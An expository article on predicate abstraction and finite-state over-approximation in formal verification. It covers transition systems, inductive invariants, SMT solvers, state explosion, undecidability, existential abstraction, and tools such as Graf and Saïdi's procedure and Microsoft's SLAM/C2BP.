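# Predicate abstraction and finite-state over-approximation: how they verify complex systems, what they have achieved, and why self-modifying agents are hard for them

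## Systems as states and transitions, and why exhaustive checking fails

Predicate abstraction is a technique for proving that a program, a circuit or some other system never does a particular wrong thing. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proof of such claims, whereas testing gives only evidence. Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi proposed the technique in 1997. It replaces the system, which may have infinitely many states, with a small finite model that a computer can search. The model records only whether a few chosen statements ("x is even", "the lock is free") are true. It is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and usually more, so a proof that the model never does the wrong thing also holds for the system. The technique is hard to apply to systems that rewrite their own code, because a proof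 about the old code may not hold for the new code.

### States, steps and runs

A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, and a relation that links each state to the states that can follow it in one step. UT Austin's *Lecture 3* roughly likens a state to the values of all the program's variables at one moment. A state may have several successors, which allows the description to include things outside the program's control, such as what a user types.

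Whoever models a program chooses what goes into the state, and a poor choice can make the model allow behavior the program doesn't have. UT Austin gives the example of a program with two loops, one that counts x up from 0 to 5 and another that counts it back down. If the state is x alone, the transition relation has to contain both "add 1" and "subtract 1", so it permits the sequence 0, 1, 2, 1, which the program can never produce. Adding one bit to the state to record which loop is running rules out that sequence.

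From here on, the example is a still smaller system. It has one integer variable, x, which starts at 0 and increases by 2 at every step. The error is x = 7. This error obviously never happens, but we want a way for a machine to prove it that also works when the answer isn't obvious.

A run is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and moves one step at a time. The counter has a single infinite run: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. A state is reachable if it lies on some run. Equivalently, the reachable set is the least set that contains the initial states and is closed under steps, meaning that no step leads out of it. The set of all integers and the set of all even integers both contain 0 and are closed under adding 2, but the least such set is {0, 2, 4, …}. The relation also covers unreachable states. For example, it contains the step from 5 to 7, although the counter never takes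 that step.

This definition suggests computing the reachable set by starting with the initial states, adding every state one step away, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. On the counter, every round adds a new state, so the computation never ends.

### Safety properties, and what testing can settle

A safety property requires that the system never reach some bad state, such as one where x equals 7. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined safety more generally, in terms of whole runs. If a run violates the property, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair it. Their examples include two processes never being in a critical section at the same time, and a server never taking a later request before an earlier one. The second example concerns the order of events, but it can also be stated as avoiding bad states if the state includes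 a record of the requests still waiting.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives the example that x must equal 3 at some time. No finite part of a run can refute this, because x might still become 3 later. Proving liveness properties requires different methods from proving safety properties. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a method for safety handles one of the two parts of any specification.

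A violation of a safety property therefore shows up in a finite run. Testing can find such violations, but it is a poor way to rule them out. Suppose someone runs the counter for a million steps and never sees a 7. A program that adds 2 a million times and then sets x to 7 would produce the same result. The counter never reaches 7 later because x passes 7 at the fourth step and only grows after that, but this is an argument about every possible step, and no amount of watching the counter would establish it.

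### Inductive invariants

An invariant is a statement that is true in every reachable state. "x ≠ 7" is an invariant of the counter, but this has to be proved. The usual way to prove an invariant is to find an inductive one, which is a statement that is true in every initial state and that every step preserves. An inductive invariant holds in all reachable states because it is true at the start of any run and remains true after each step. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* points out that the check involves only single steps, whereas a direct proof would have to deal with infinitely many paths.

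The statement "x ≠ 7" is true at 0, but not every step preserves it, because 5 satisfies it and a step from 5 leads to 7. A pair of states like this is a counterexample to induction. Since the counter never reaches 5, the pair shows that "x ≠ 7" carries too little information to exclude 5, not that the counter has an error.

The property "x is even" is enough to prove that the counter never reaches the error, even if it runs forever. Zero is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and the error value, 7, is odd. Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, calls these three checks initiation, consecution and sufficiency. Each takes only a line.

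The hard part was thinking of evenness, which "x ≠ 7" doesn't mention. Two other examples also need a fact that the original claim leaves out. In the University of Washington lecture, a robot on a grid starts at (0, 5), moves either one square north or one square southeast, and must stay out of a circle of radius 3 around the origin. "Outside the circle" is true of every position it can reach, but it is not inductive, because a robot at (0, −4) could step north into the circle. "The two coordinates add up to at least 5" is inductive, because a southeast move leaves the sum unchanged and a northward move raises it. It also keeps the robot out of the circle, where the sum is always less than 5. In Rümmer's example, a program computes Fibonacci numbers with two variables, a and b, and the claim is that a never goes negative. That is true but not inductive, because it allows b to be −1, and the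 program could then copy that value to a. "Both a and b are at least 0" is inductive.

The set of reachable states is itself an inductive invariant, and it is the strongest one, but it is seldom necessary for a proof. Evenness is enough for the proof about the counter, even though it allows values such as −2 and −400 that the counter never reaches.

### What an SMT solver does

Once somebody has proposed an invariant, a machine can check it. The standard tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a logical formula over integers, arrays or similar data. It returns "satisfiable", usually with values that make the formula true, or "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values do. On hard formulas it may also stop without an answer or run out of time. The solver combines a procedure for and/or/not logic with procedures for particular kinds of data, such as arithmetic. Verification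 tools mostly use formulas without "for all" and "there exists" because, as Rümmer explains, this keeps them within logics that have a decision procedure.

To check that a step preserves evenness, we give the solver a formula that describes a failure. If x′ is the value after the step, the formula is "x is even, and x′ = x + 2, and x′ is odd". The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which rules out a failure for every integer at once. For the property "x ≠ 7", the formula is "x ≠ 7, and x′ = x + 2, and x′ = 7". This is satisfiable with x = 5, the counterexample to induction from before.

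The same solver can also search for errors directly. Bounded model checking encodes the first k steps of a run as a formula (x₀ = 0, x₁ = x₀ + 2, and so on up to x_k) and adds the condition that at least one of these values is 7. A satisfying assignment would be an actual run that reaches the error. For programs with inputs, this is far stronger than ordinary testing because one query covers every input for k steps. But as Rümmer notes, an "unsatisfiable" result can mean either that the system is safe or that k was too small. The counter gives "unsatisfiable" for every k anyone tries, and none of these results rules out an error at step k + 1.

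### Model checking and state explosion

Model checking verifies a finite system by examining every reachable state, so nobody has to invent an invariant. Clarke writes in *Model Checking* that he and his students E. A. Emerson and A. P. Sistla proposed it for concurrent systems in the early 1980s, at roughly the same time as Joseph Sifakis and J. P. Queille in Grenoble. In its simplest form, the states are the nodes of a graph and the steps are its arrows. The checker starts from the initial states, follows every arrow, and records each state it visits. Because the graph is finite, the search must end. If it reaches a bad state, the path there is a counterexample that an engineer can study. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds and the set of visited states is an inductive invariant.

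This search works if the counter is stored in a 32-bit register, which can hold 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion. Adding 2 to the largest even value wraps round to 0, so the search visits the 2^31 even values and stops. None of them is 7, which proves that the counter never reaches 7. At a billion states a second, the search takes about two seconds.

With a second, independent 32-bit variable, there may be 2^64 combinations, which would take about 585 years to check at the same speed. Each new component multiplies the count, a problem known as state explosion. In *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) says a modern model checker can easily handle a system of 1,024 states, the number given by ten one-bit memory elements. He then calculates that the level-one cache of a single Intel Core i7 core has 2^(64,000 × 8) states, a number with about 154,000 digits. Even a much smaller circuit with 500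 one-bit registers has up to 2^500 states, or roughly 3 × 10^150. Many of them may be unreachable, but identifying those is the problem the search was meant to solve.

Engineers routinely build circuits of that size. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues worked on a Fujitsu design with about 500 latches (one-bit registers) in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*. Neither their enhanced version of a standard model checker nor a rival tool could verify it without abstraction.

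Listing states one at a time is the crudest form of search. A single formula can instead stand for an enormous set of states, as "x is even" does. In 1987 Ken McMillan used a compact data structure for such formulas, the binary decision diagram, to verify some examples with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements raised the figure past 10^120. A system with far fewer states may still be too hard to verify this way, because an irregular design may have no short description, whereas a very regular one can have one however many states it has. In 2003 Clarke and colleagues, who report both figures, still called state explosion a major hurdle for large industrial designs. In 2019 Tripakis called it the number one problem in formal verification and still unsolved, though he thought the situation was much better than 40 years earlier.

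### What no algorithm can decide

If x is again a true integer with no upper limit, the search of the graph never finishes. No algorithm, however clever, returns the right verdict for every program.

The oldest result of this kind concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly for every program and every input. If such an algorithm H existed, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H returns, so H is wrong in that case.

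Checking safety is at least as hard as the halting problem. Given any program that does not use the variable x, we can set x to 0 at the beginning and add a last line that sets x to 7. The new program reaches x = 7 exactly when the original stops. An algorithm that decided for every program whether it can reach x = 7 would therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much broader result. He worked with the sets of numbers that programs can list, but in modern terms his theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. It follows, for example, that no algorithm can tell in general whether a given machine accepts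 any input at all, or whether it accepts the string 0100 (Hadzilacos, 2024, *Rice's Theorem*). The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, some of which are easy to decide, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not forbid a proof about a particular one. Rice himself wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The counter, for example, has infinitely many reachable states, yet three one-line checks were enough to verify it. The theorem also does not apply to systems with finitely many states, where exhaustive search always gives an answer in principle and the obstacle is the number of states. Strictly speaking, every physical computer is such a system, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 2^(10^11) states, far too many to search.

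The results of Turing and Rice rule out a verification tool that accepts any program, always answers and is always right, so every tool has to give up one of these properties. It may accept only certain kinds of programs, but this restriction is hard to enforce on an agent that can replace any part of itself. It may sometimes run forever or return "unknown". Or it may check a finite model that allows all of the system's behaviour and more, so its proofs are sound but some of its alarms are false.

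## Replacing a system by a finite model that allows more behaviour

To build the finite model, we choose a function h that sends each real state to an abstract state. An abstract state stands for all the real states that h sends to it. For the counter, h might send every even integer to one abstract state and every odd integer to another, which reduces infinitely many states to two.

The model also needs initial states and steps. An abstract state is initial if at least one real state in its group is initial. An abstract state a leads to an abstract state b (possibly a itself) if some real state in a's group leads to some real state in b's group. In symbols:

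a → b if and only if there are real states s and t with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and s → t.

One such pair is enough, even if no other state in a's group has a step into b's. This construction is called existential abstraction, after the words "there are". Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) worked out its theory for model checking in *Model Checking and Abstraction*. They call the result the minimal abstraction because removing any of its steps would leave some real step without a counterpart. In practice, the minimal model often takes too much computation to build, so tools use one with some extra steps.

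### Why a proof on the model holds for the system

If s₀, s₁, s₂, … is a run of the real system, then h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a run of the model. The state h(s₀) is initial in the model because s₀ is initial in the system, and the model can step from each h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁) because the system can step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁.

An abstract state is an error state if its group contains at least one real error state. If a run of the system reaches an error, its image in the model reaches an abstract error state. So if the model can't reach an abstract error state, the system can't reach an error.

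This argument establishes soundness for safety properties, and it applies to infinite-state systems too because it doesn't depend on the number of states. It requires only that every real initial state and every real step has a counterpart in the model, so extra steps in the model don't invalidate a proof.

### The counter with two predicates, and with one

Predicate abstraction is existential abstraction in which h maps each state to the truth values of a chosen finite list of predicates. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, and often fewer, because some combinations are impossible. In an example from *Predicate Abstraction* (Vojnar, Šimáček and Konečný, 2024), x and y each range over 0, 1 and 2, and the predicates are "x = y", "x < y" and "y = 2". The nine real states fall into five groups. If x and y were 64-bit integers, there would be 2^128 real states but only six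 groups.

For the counter, the predicates "x is even" and "x = 7" allow three of the four combinations of truth values, because no integer is both even and equal to 7.

| Abstract state | Integers in its group | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| even, not 7 | …, −2, 0, 2, 4, … | itself |
| odd, not 7 | …, 3, 5, 9, 11, … | itself (1 → 3) and "odd, 7" (5 → 7) |
| odd, 7 | 7 | "odd, not 7" (7 → 9) |

The search starts at "even, not 7", because x starts at 0. The only step from there leads back to the same abstract state, so the search ends after visiting one state, and the counter is safe. The model contains a step into the error, but no run reaches the state where that step begins.

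The visited abstract state represents the statement "x is even and x ≠ 7". As in an ordinary finite search, the visited set is an inductive invariant. It is also an invariant of the real system, because any real step out of the visited groups would have led the search to another abstract state. Conversely, suppose some and/or/not combination of the predicates is an inductive invariant that excludes the error. This combination contains each group either entirely or not at all, so the search of the minimal model never leaves it. The search therefore succeeds exactly when such a combination exists. Someone still has to think of evenness as a predicate, but the search automatically finds how to combine it with the others.

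If we drop evenness and keep only the predicate "x = 7", the model has two abstract states, "not 7" and "7". The state "not 7" is initial because its group contains 0, and it leads to "7" because its group also contains 5, which steps to 7. The search therefore reports a two-state run from "not 7" to "7". No real run matches it, because the counter starts at 0 and the only step from 0 leads to 2. A run to an error that exists in the model but not in the real system is called a spurious counterexample. This one arises because the model puts 0 and 5 in the same group, so its run can enter the group at 0 and leave it from 5, although the counter can never get from 0 to 5.

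An alarm on the model therefore needs further checking. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, calls this weak preservation. A property true of the model is true of the system, but a property false of the model may be true or false of the system. Strong preservation, where the model and the system always agree, holds if all the states in a group have steps into the same groups. Parity meets this condition, since even numbers lead only to even numbers and odd to odd. The two-state parity model therefore gives the right answer to every question about the counter that mentions only parity. The grouping by "x = 7" doesn't meet the condition, since 5 leads to 7 and 0 doesn't. In the experience of Clarke and colleagues, requiring an exact model generally allows very little simplification, so a small model usually comes with false alarms.

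### A multiplier checked by remainders

Parity is the remainder after division by 2, and other remainders are just as useful. Clarke and colleagues used remainders to verify a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, so a model that stores remainders can compute the product's remainder. Their model keeps one factor in full, because its individual bits control when the circuit adds, and replaces the other factor and the output with their remainders modulo m.

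They did this for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. By the Chinese remainder theorem, two non-negative numbers below 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 32 = 110,880 are equal if they have the same remainder for all five values of m. A 16-bit output is at most 65,535, so the five results together prove that it is correct. The verification took just under 30 minutes on a Sun 4 workstation. Checking the same formulas on the circuit without abstraction was impractical.

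The specification had a gap, because a circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed. To close it, they used a different map, which replaces each number by its length in bits. If the lengths of the two factors add up to 16 or less, the product fits in 16 bits, and if they add up to 18 or more, it doesn't. If they add up to 17, whether the product fits depends on the actual numbers, which this map discards, so they checked the overflow signal only for the other sums.

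### Claims about every run, and claims that some run exists

The soundness argument extends beyond safety. It applies to any property required of every run, provided that the states in a group all agree on the facts the property mentions. If every run of the model has the property, then so does the image of every real run, and therefore so does the real run. This covers "every request is eventually granted" as well as the safety property "two processes are never in their critical sections together".

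A claim that some run exists in the model does not carry over to the system, because the abstraction may have added that run. For example, the model with only the predicate "x = 7" has a run that reaches 7, but the counter doesn't. Grumberg gives a more practical example, the claim that a system can return to a reset state from any state. The model might contain a way back that the system lacks.

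Deadlocks cause the same problem. A deadlocked state of the real system doesn't show up in the model if any other state in its group has a successor. Clarke and colleagues recommend proving the stronger property that the system always makes progress. A footnote adds that one of them thinks this is the right goal anyway, because he prefers systems that will do something useful to systems that only might.

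### Under-approximation

To show that a run exists, we need a model that leaves behaviour out instead of adding it. In such an under-approximation, abstract state a has a step to abstract state b only if every real state in a's group has a step to some real state in b's group. Vojnar and colleagues call these "must" steps, and the steps of existential abstraction "may" steps.

A run made of must steps has a real counterpart if its first group contains an initial state. That initial state has a step into the second group, because every state in the first group has one. The state it reaches has a step into the third group for the same reason, and so on. If every state in the last group is an error, the real system can reach an error.

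Finding no error in such a model, however, does not prove that the system has none. Suppose the error is x = 8, which the counter reaches at its fourth step, and the predicates are "x is even" and "x = 8". The initial group, "even, not 8", contains both 0, which leads to 2, and 6, which leads to 8. Since 2 and 8 belong to different groups, there is no must step from the initial group, and the model never reaches the error. Testing and bounded model checking have the same limitation.

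Grumberg also describes a model that contains both kinds of step. A model checker uses the may steps to check claims about every run and the must steps to check claims that some run exists, so any claim it proves about the model is also true of the system. The drawback is that it can fail to prove both a claim and its negation. With the predicates just given, it can prove neither "some run reaches 8" nor "no run reaches 8", so it returns "unknown".

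### The trouble with "eventually"

A liveness property such as "x eventually exceeds 100" is a claim about every run, so it would carry over to the real system if it were true of the model, but usually it isn't. With the single predicate "x > 100", for example, the group "x ≤ 100" leads to itself because 0 leads to 2. The model therefore has a run that stays at or below 100 forever, although the real counter passes 100 at its 51st step.

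Finite systems have this problem too. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) use a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow. If a model merges green and yellow into a single state "go", it can stay at "go" for ever, although the real light always returns to red. A machine can tell that this loop is spurious. If a real run goes round an abstract loop more times than there are states in the loop's smallest group, it must visit some real state twice, and the loop is real. "Go" has two states, so the machine only has to look for a real run with three "go" states in a row, and there isn't one. For the counter, the test sets no limit on how many rounds to check, because the group "x ≤ 100" is infinite.

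More predicates help only sometimes. Adding "x = 0", "x = 2" and so on up to "x = 100" removes the loop for a counter that starts at 0. But if x may start at any negative integer, no finite list of predicates on states is enough. Any such list gives the model some finite number n of abstract states at or below 100. If x starts so low that it takes more than n steps to get past 100, the corresponding run of the model visits some abstract state twice before x passes 100, and the model can repeat the steps between those visits for ever.

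The standard repair is a ranking argument. We assign a non-negative integer to each state short of the goal and show that every step from such a state lowers it or reaches the goal. For the counter, 100 − x works, because it is a non-negative integer while x is at most 100, and every step lowers it by 2. A non-negative integer can't keep falling for ever, so x must eventually exceed 100, wherever it started. An SMT solver can check the claim about a single step, much as it checks an inductive invariant. More complicated programs may need to rank states by something other than integers, but any well-founded ordering works, meaning one in which nothing can descend for ever. Pnueli, Podelski and Rybalchenko point out that the existing proof rules for infinite-state systems require the user to supply this ordering, which is difficult in the same way as inventing an invariant.

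Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Transition Predicate Abstraction and Fair Termination*, moved part of this work into the abstraction itself. They call the restriction to safety an "inherent limitation" of predicate abstraction, previously overcome only by annotating the finite model by hand. Their method uses predicates about a step instead of a state, such as "x is larger after the step than before". The counter's loop is then labelled "x was at most 100, and it grew", and no sequence of integers can repeat such a step for ever. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2005) present the first refinement algorithm for termination. They say that finding a useful notion of spurious counterexample for liveness in infinite-state programs had been an open problem until then.

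### Abstract interpretation and Galois connections

Existential abstraction is a special case of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The theory covers any analysis that computes with descriptions of sets of states instead of the sets themselves. Compilers had already used such analyses, for example to find which variables a later part of the program still needs.

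The theory usually links sets and descriptions by a Galois connection, a pair of maps written α and γ. The map α takes a set of real states to the most precise description that covers it, and γ takes a description to the set of all states that fit it. Suppose the available descriptions are "no integer", "even", "odd" and "any integer". Then α takes the set {0, 4} to "even", and γ takes "even" to the set of all even integers. Applying α and then γ may add states, as it does here, but must never lose any. Applying γ and then α must give a description at least as precise as the original. Both maps must also preserve order, so that a larger set never gets a more precise description.

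These conditions guarantee that every set has a best description. Some families of descriptions don't provide one. Polygons, for example, have no best description of a disc, because for any polygon that contains the disc, another fits more tightly.

In existential abstraction, a description is a set of abstract states. The map α applies h to each member of a set of real states, and γ returns all the real states that a set of abstract states represents. Each round of the search applies γ, follows the real steps, and applies α to the result. The counter's false alarm arises because, with "x = 7" as the only predicate, α takes {0} to "not 7", and γ takes "not 7" to every integer except 7, including 5.

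The general theory allows descriptions to overlap, whereas h puts each real state in exactly one group. It also allows infinitely many descriptions, such as all intervals of numbers, although the analysis may then need an extra technique called widening to make it stop. Clarke and colleagues gave up some of this freedom to automate the method. A compiler's designers can work out an abstraction by hand, once, and accept some imprecision in return for speed on very large programs. A person verifying a circuit needs more precision and often a new abstraction for each problem, so the 1994 system derived the abstract operations automatically and handled only finite data. Cousot and Cousot (1999) credit Clarke's group with introducing the idea of replacing an infinite or very large system with a finite one that existing algorithms can check, which they call "semi-verification".

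## Computing the finite model from a set of predicates

For the counter, we could find the steps of the finite model by inspection. A tool can't search a group state by state, because the group may be infinite, so it has to express the question of whether a step exists as a logical formula and pass it to a theorem prover or an SMT solver. The number of these queries largely determines how many predicates the tool can handle.

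### Graf and Saïdi's procedure

In *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, Graf and Saïdi (1997) describe a system as a list of guarded assignments. Each has a condition, called the guard, and the new values that the variables take if the guard holds. Their tool starts at the abstract initial state and considers every assignment in turn. If the abstract state rules out the guard, the assignment adds no successor. Otherwise, for each predicate, the tool uses the theorem prover PVS to try to prove that the predicate must be true after the assignment or that it must be false. If PVS proves neither, the tool adds successors with both values. It repeats this for each new abstract state until no more appear.

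The counter has one assignment, x := x + 2, whose guard is always true. With the predicates "x is even" and "x = 7", the search starts at "even, not 7". PVS can prove that x + 2 is even. It can't prove that x + 2 equals 7, but it can prove that x + 2 differs from 7, since x would have to be 5 for them to be equal, and 5 is odd. The only successor is therefore "even, not 7" again, and the construction ends after three queries without considering any odd numbers.

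A theorem prover sometimes fails to prove a true claim. The model then allows the predicate to be either true or false, which adds a step that may cause a false alarm but can't cause an error to be missed. Nobody has to help the prover with difficult claims, so the construction is automatic once someone has chosen the predicates.

For p assignments and l predicates, Graf and Saïdi count at most 2pl + 1 proofs for each abstract state, and there may be 2^l abstract states. The actual number of proofs is much smaller, because many assignments leave most predicates unchanged and the search reaches only some of the states. Still, they thought a few thousand successor computations were about the limit. Every claim already proved remains true in the finer model created by adding a predicate, so the earlier work can be reused.

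Their first example was the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel and tags each one with a bit so the receiver can recognise repeats. The list of received messages must equal the list of sent messages, or lack only the latest. Their earlier method, which searched for an inductive invariant by working backwards from this requirement, never finished. The new tool used two predicates, which recorded whether the bits on the message and on its acknowledgement had the expected values. It submitted 34 claims to PVS and built a 5-state model in 68 seconds. This model was too coarse to prove the requirement, and adding the two halves of the requirement as predicates didn't help. The proof succeeded once they also added the predicate that the message in the channel was the last one sent.

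The second example was a protocol from Philips that sends packets of messages and stops after a set number of retries. The packets could have any length and the retry limit could be any positive number, so the system had infinitely many states. Graf and Saïdi took 19 predicates from the guards. These allow 524,288 combinations of truth values, but the model had only 475 states and 685 steps. Building it took five hours on a Sparc 10 workstation. A model checker then verified that the sender and the receiver never give their clients contradictory reports about a packet. A coarser model was enough to verify the order of the messages.

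Other researchers had already proved this protocol correct with theorem provers, but they had to supply strong invariants by hand. One of those proofs needed 57, according to Saïdi and Shankar (1999) in *Abstract and Model Check while you Prove*. Their improved method needed five predicates and built the model in about 100 seconds. The user still has to find the predicates, but a predicate is easier to supply than an invariant because the user doesn't have to work out when it holds.

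### Weakest preconditions

The claims PVS receives are about the state after an assignment, but the tool can rewrite them as claims about the state before it. The weakest precondition of a predicate φ for a statement S, written WP(S, φ), is the most general condition before S that guarantees φ afterwards. If S assigns to an ordinary variable, we get WP(S, φ) by replacing that variable in φ with the assigned expression. For example, "x = 7" holds after x := x + 2 exactly when x + 2 = 7 held before, so the weakest precondition is "x = 5".

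Often this condition isn't one of the chosen predicates, and the tool has to find out which combinations of the predicates imply it. *Automatic Predicate Abstraction of C Programs*, by Ball, Majumdar and colleagues (2001), gives an example with the predicates "x < 5" and "x = 2" and the assignment x := x + 1. The weakest precondition of "x < 5" is "x < 4". The two predicates can't express that, but "x = 2" implies it. So if the bit for "x = 2" is true before the assignment, the bit for "x < 5" is true after it.

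In general, a statement S changes the bit for φ as follows:

- It becomes true if the current bits imply WP(S, φ).
- It becomes false if the current bits imply WP(S, not φ).
- Otherwise it takes an arbitrary value, and the model checker explores both.

With "x = 7" as the only predicate, the counter's model has a single bit. The weakest preconditions of "x = 7" and "x ≠ 7" are "x = 5" and "x ≠ 5". Neither value of the bit implies "x = 5", so neither guarantees that the bit will be true next. If the bit is true now, x is 7, not 5, so the bit becomes false. If it is false now, x might or might not be 5, so the model allows either new value. Allowing both values causes the model's false alarm.

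With "x is even" as a second predicate, the weakest precondition of evenness is that x + 2 is even, which is equivalent to x being even, so that bit keeps its value. If x is even, it can't be 5, so the bit for "x = 7" becomes false. That bit gets an arbitrary value only when x is odd and not 7, and the search never reaches such a state.

### Boolean programs

Ball, Majumdar and colleagues applied this rule to C programs in a tool called C2BP, part of the SLAM project at Microsoft Research. C2BP produces a Boolean program, which has the same loops, branches and procedures as the original but only true-or-false variables, one for each predicate.

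*Boolean and Cartesian Abstraction for Model Checking C Programs* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2001) gives an example with four integer variables, w, x, y and z. A loop sets z to 0 and copies y into x. Then, if w is non-zero, it adds 1 to x and sets z to 1. The loop repeats while x and y differ. After the loop, the program reaches an error if z is non-zero. The predicates are "z = 0" and "x = y".

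| Statement | Bit for "z = 0" | Bit for "x = y" |
|---|---|---|
| z := 0 | becomes true | keeps its value |
| x := y | keeps its value | becomes true |
| x := x + 1 | keeps its value | becomes false if it was true, otherwise arbitrary |
| z := 1 | becomes false | keeps its value |

No predicate mentions w, so the Boolean program can either enter the branch or skip it. If it skips the branch, both bits stay true and the loop ends with z = 0. If it enters the branch, both bits become false and the loop repeats. The loop can therefore end only with z = 0, and the error is unreachable for all integer values.

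The Boolean program keeps as much of a condition as the predicates can express. Suppose the condition is a ≤ x and the predicates are "a ≤ 0" and "x = 0". On the branch where the condition holds, the program discards any run in which x = 0 is true and a ≤ 0 is false, because a ≤ x and x = 0 together imply a ≤ 0.

Graf and Saïdi's tool computed successors only for abstract states that the search had reached. C2BP translates each procedure before its starting states are known, so the translation has to cover all possible ones. For each bit, it looks for conjunctions of predicates and negated predicates that imply the weakest precondition. With 23 predicates there are 3^23 − 1 candidate conjunctions, or about 94 billion. C2BP tries the shortest first. Once a conjunction implies the precondition or contradicts it, the tool can skip every longer one that contains it. It also leaves out predicates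 unrelated to the variables involved, and it doesn't update bits that the statement can't affect.

With these shortcuts, C2BP called the theorem prover 5,509 times for a 6,500-line floppy-disk driver with 23 predicates. The search can also be limited to conjunctions of at most three predicates, which leaves 15,226 candidates for each condition. This limit can make the abstraction less precise but keeps it sound, and Ball and colleagues found it precise enough in most cases. Theorem proving took up most of C2BP's running time. The model checker then took under 10 seconds on each Boolean program in their experiments.

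### Exact and Cartesian abstraction

The update rule computes each bit separately, which can lose information about how the bits are related. For example, a block of code might copy an unknown number u into both x and y, with the predicates "x = 0" and "y = 0". Both predicates have the weakest precondition "u = 0". No predicate mentions u, so both bits become arbitrary and the model has four possible results. Two of them are impossible in the real program, because x and y are equal after the block and so are either both zero or both non-zero. If the program later treats "x is zero and y isn't" as an error, checking the model produces a false alarm.

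The exact abstraction, usually called Boolean abstraction, keeps only the two possible results. Cartesian abstraction records whether each predicate is true, false or unknown, and allows every combination of the unknown values. For a given abstract state and n predicates, Cartesian abstraction needs a number of solver queries proportional to n, while the exact method has to find every possible combination, of which there may be up to 2^n.

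*Software Model Checking via Large-Block Encoding* (Beyer, Cimatti and colleagues, 2009) describes how to do this with an SMT solver. We add a true-or-false variable for each predicate to the block's formula, then use the solver to find every assignment to these variables that satisfies the formula. For the copying block, the solver might first return "both true". We exclude that answer and run the solver again, and it returns "both false". After we exclude that too, the formula is unsatisfiable, so there are no other results.

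Before solvers could enumerate answers efficiently, Saïdi and Shankar found another way to reduce the work. The exact abstraction of a set of states is the strongest and/or/not combination of the predicates that holds throughout the set. With k predicates there are 2^(2^k) different combinations, or about 4.3 billion for k = 5. But every combination is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses, where a clause joins predicates or negated predicates with "or". Testing each clause separately is enough, and takes at most 3^k − 1 tests, or 242 for k = 5. The computation can also stop early, because the clauses proved so far already describe an over-approximation. SRI International's *Predicate Abstraction in PVS* documents the PVS command based on this work and describes a setting that limits the number of queries, with a sound result at any limit.

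Cartesian abstraction would be far less useful if the tool merged the results of different paths. In the loop with z, the branch leaves the two bits either both true or both false. Merging these results into "unknown, unknown" would allow z ≠ 0 together with x = y, so the loop could end with z non-zero and the proof would fail. SLAM's model checker avoids this by storing the set of bit combinations that can occur at each point in the program. Ball and colleagues proved that, with this and a related refinement, updating bits separately loses no precision at a statement that takes each combination of bits to at most one combination.

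The remaining loss of precision comes from statements that leave the values of several related predicates undetermined. An example is the assignment x := y with the predicates "x > 5", "x < 5" and "y = 5". If y isn't 5, exactly one of the two predicates about x is true afterwards, but Cartesian abstraction also allows both or neither. C2BP can exclude "both" by adding a constraint that the predicates may not contradict each other. This constraint can't exclude "neither", because x can be 5 in other states.

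Adding a predicate can also restore a lost relation. If we add the predicate "x = y" to the copying block, the predicate's bit becomes true after the block, and the constraint then excludes any state where only one of x and y is zero.

### Abstracting whole blocks

In the copying example, we treated the two assignments as one step. If we abstract x := u and y := u one at a time, even the exact method gives all four results. After the first assignment, the model records only whether x is zero, not that x equals u. So when the second assignment copies u into y, the bit for "y = 0" can be true or false regardless of the bit for "x = 0".

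Abstracting a block of statements as a whole also makes Cartesian abstraction more precise. Suppose a program copies x into a temporary variable t and then copies t into y, again with the predicates "x = 0" and "y = 0". For the second assignment alone, the weakest precondition of "y = 0" is "t = 0", which the model can't express, so the bit for "y = 0" becomes arbitrary. For the two assignments together, the weakest precondition is "x = 0", so the new bit for y is a copy of the bit for x, and the model needs no predicate about t.

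SLAM's first version abstracted one statement at a time. Its successor, described in *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010), abstracts sequences of assignments and conditions. It combines the conditions in a sequence into one test at the start, rewritten in terms of the initial values, and then updates all the bits at once. The update is still Cartesian, so SLAM2 would get the block with t right but still allow all four results for the block with u. Because the abstraction is more precise, the tool has to find fewer predicates. Ball and colleagues give the greater precision as one of three reasons why SLAM2 raised fewer false alarms on Windows drivers.

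Large-block encoding, the method of Beyer and colleagues, combines branches as well as sequences. It merges two consecutive statements into one step, and two alternative branches into one step whose formula joins the branches' formulas with "or". Repeating this turns any loop-free part of a program into a single step. In one of their examples, a program tests three flags and sets a variable for each flag that is on, then tests the flags again and checks those variables. A tool that follows each statement separately explores a different path for each of the eight combinations of flags, and would explore 2^n paths for n flags. Large-block encoding represents the whole program as one step.

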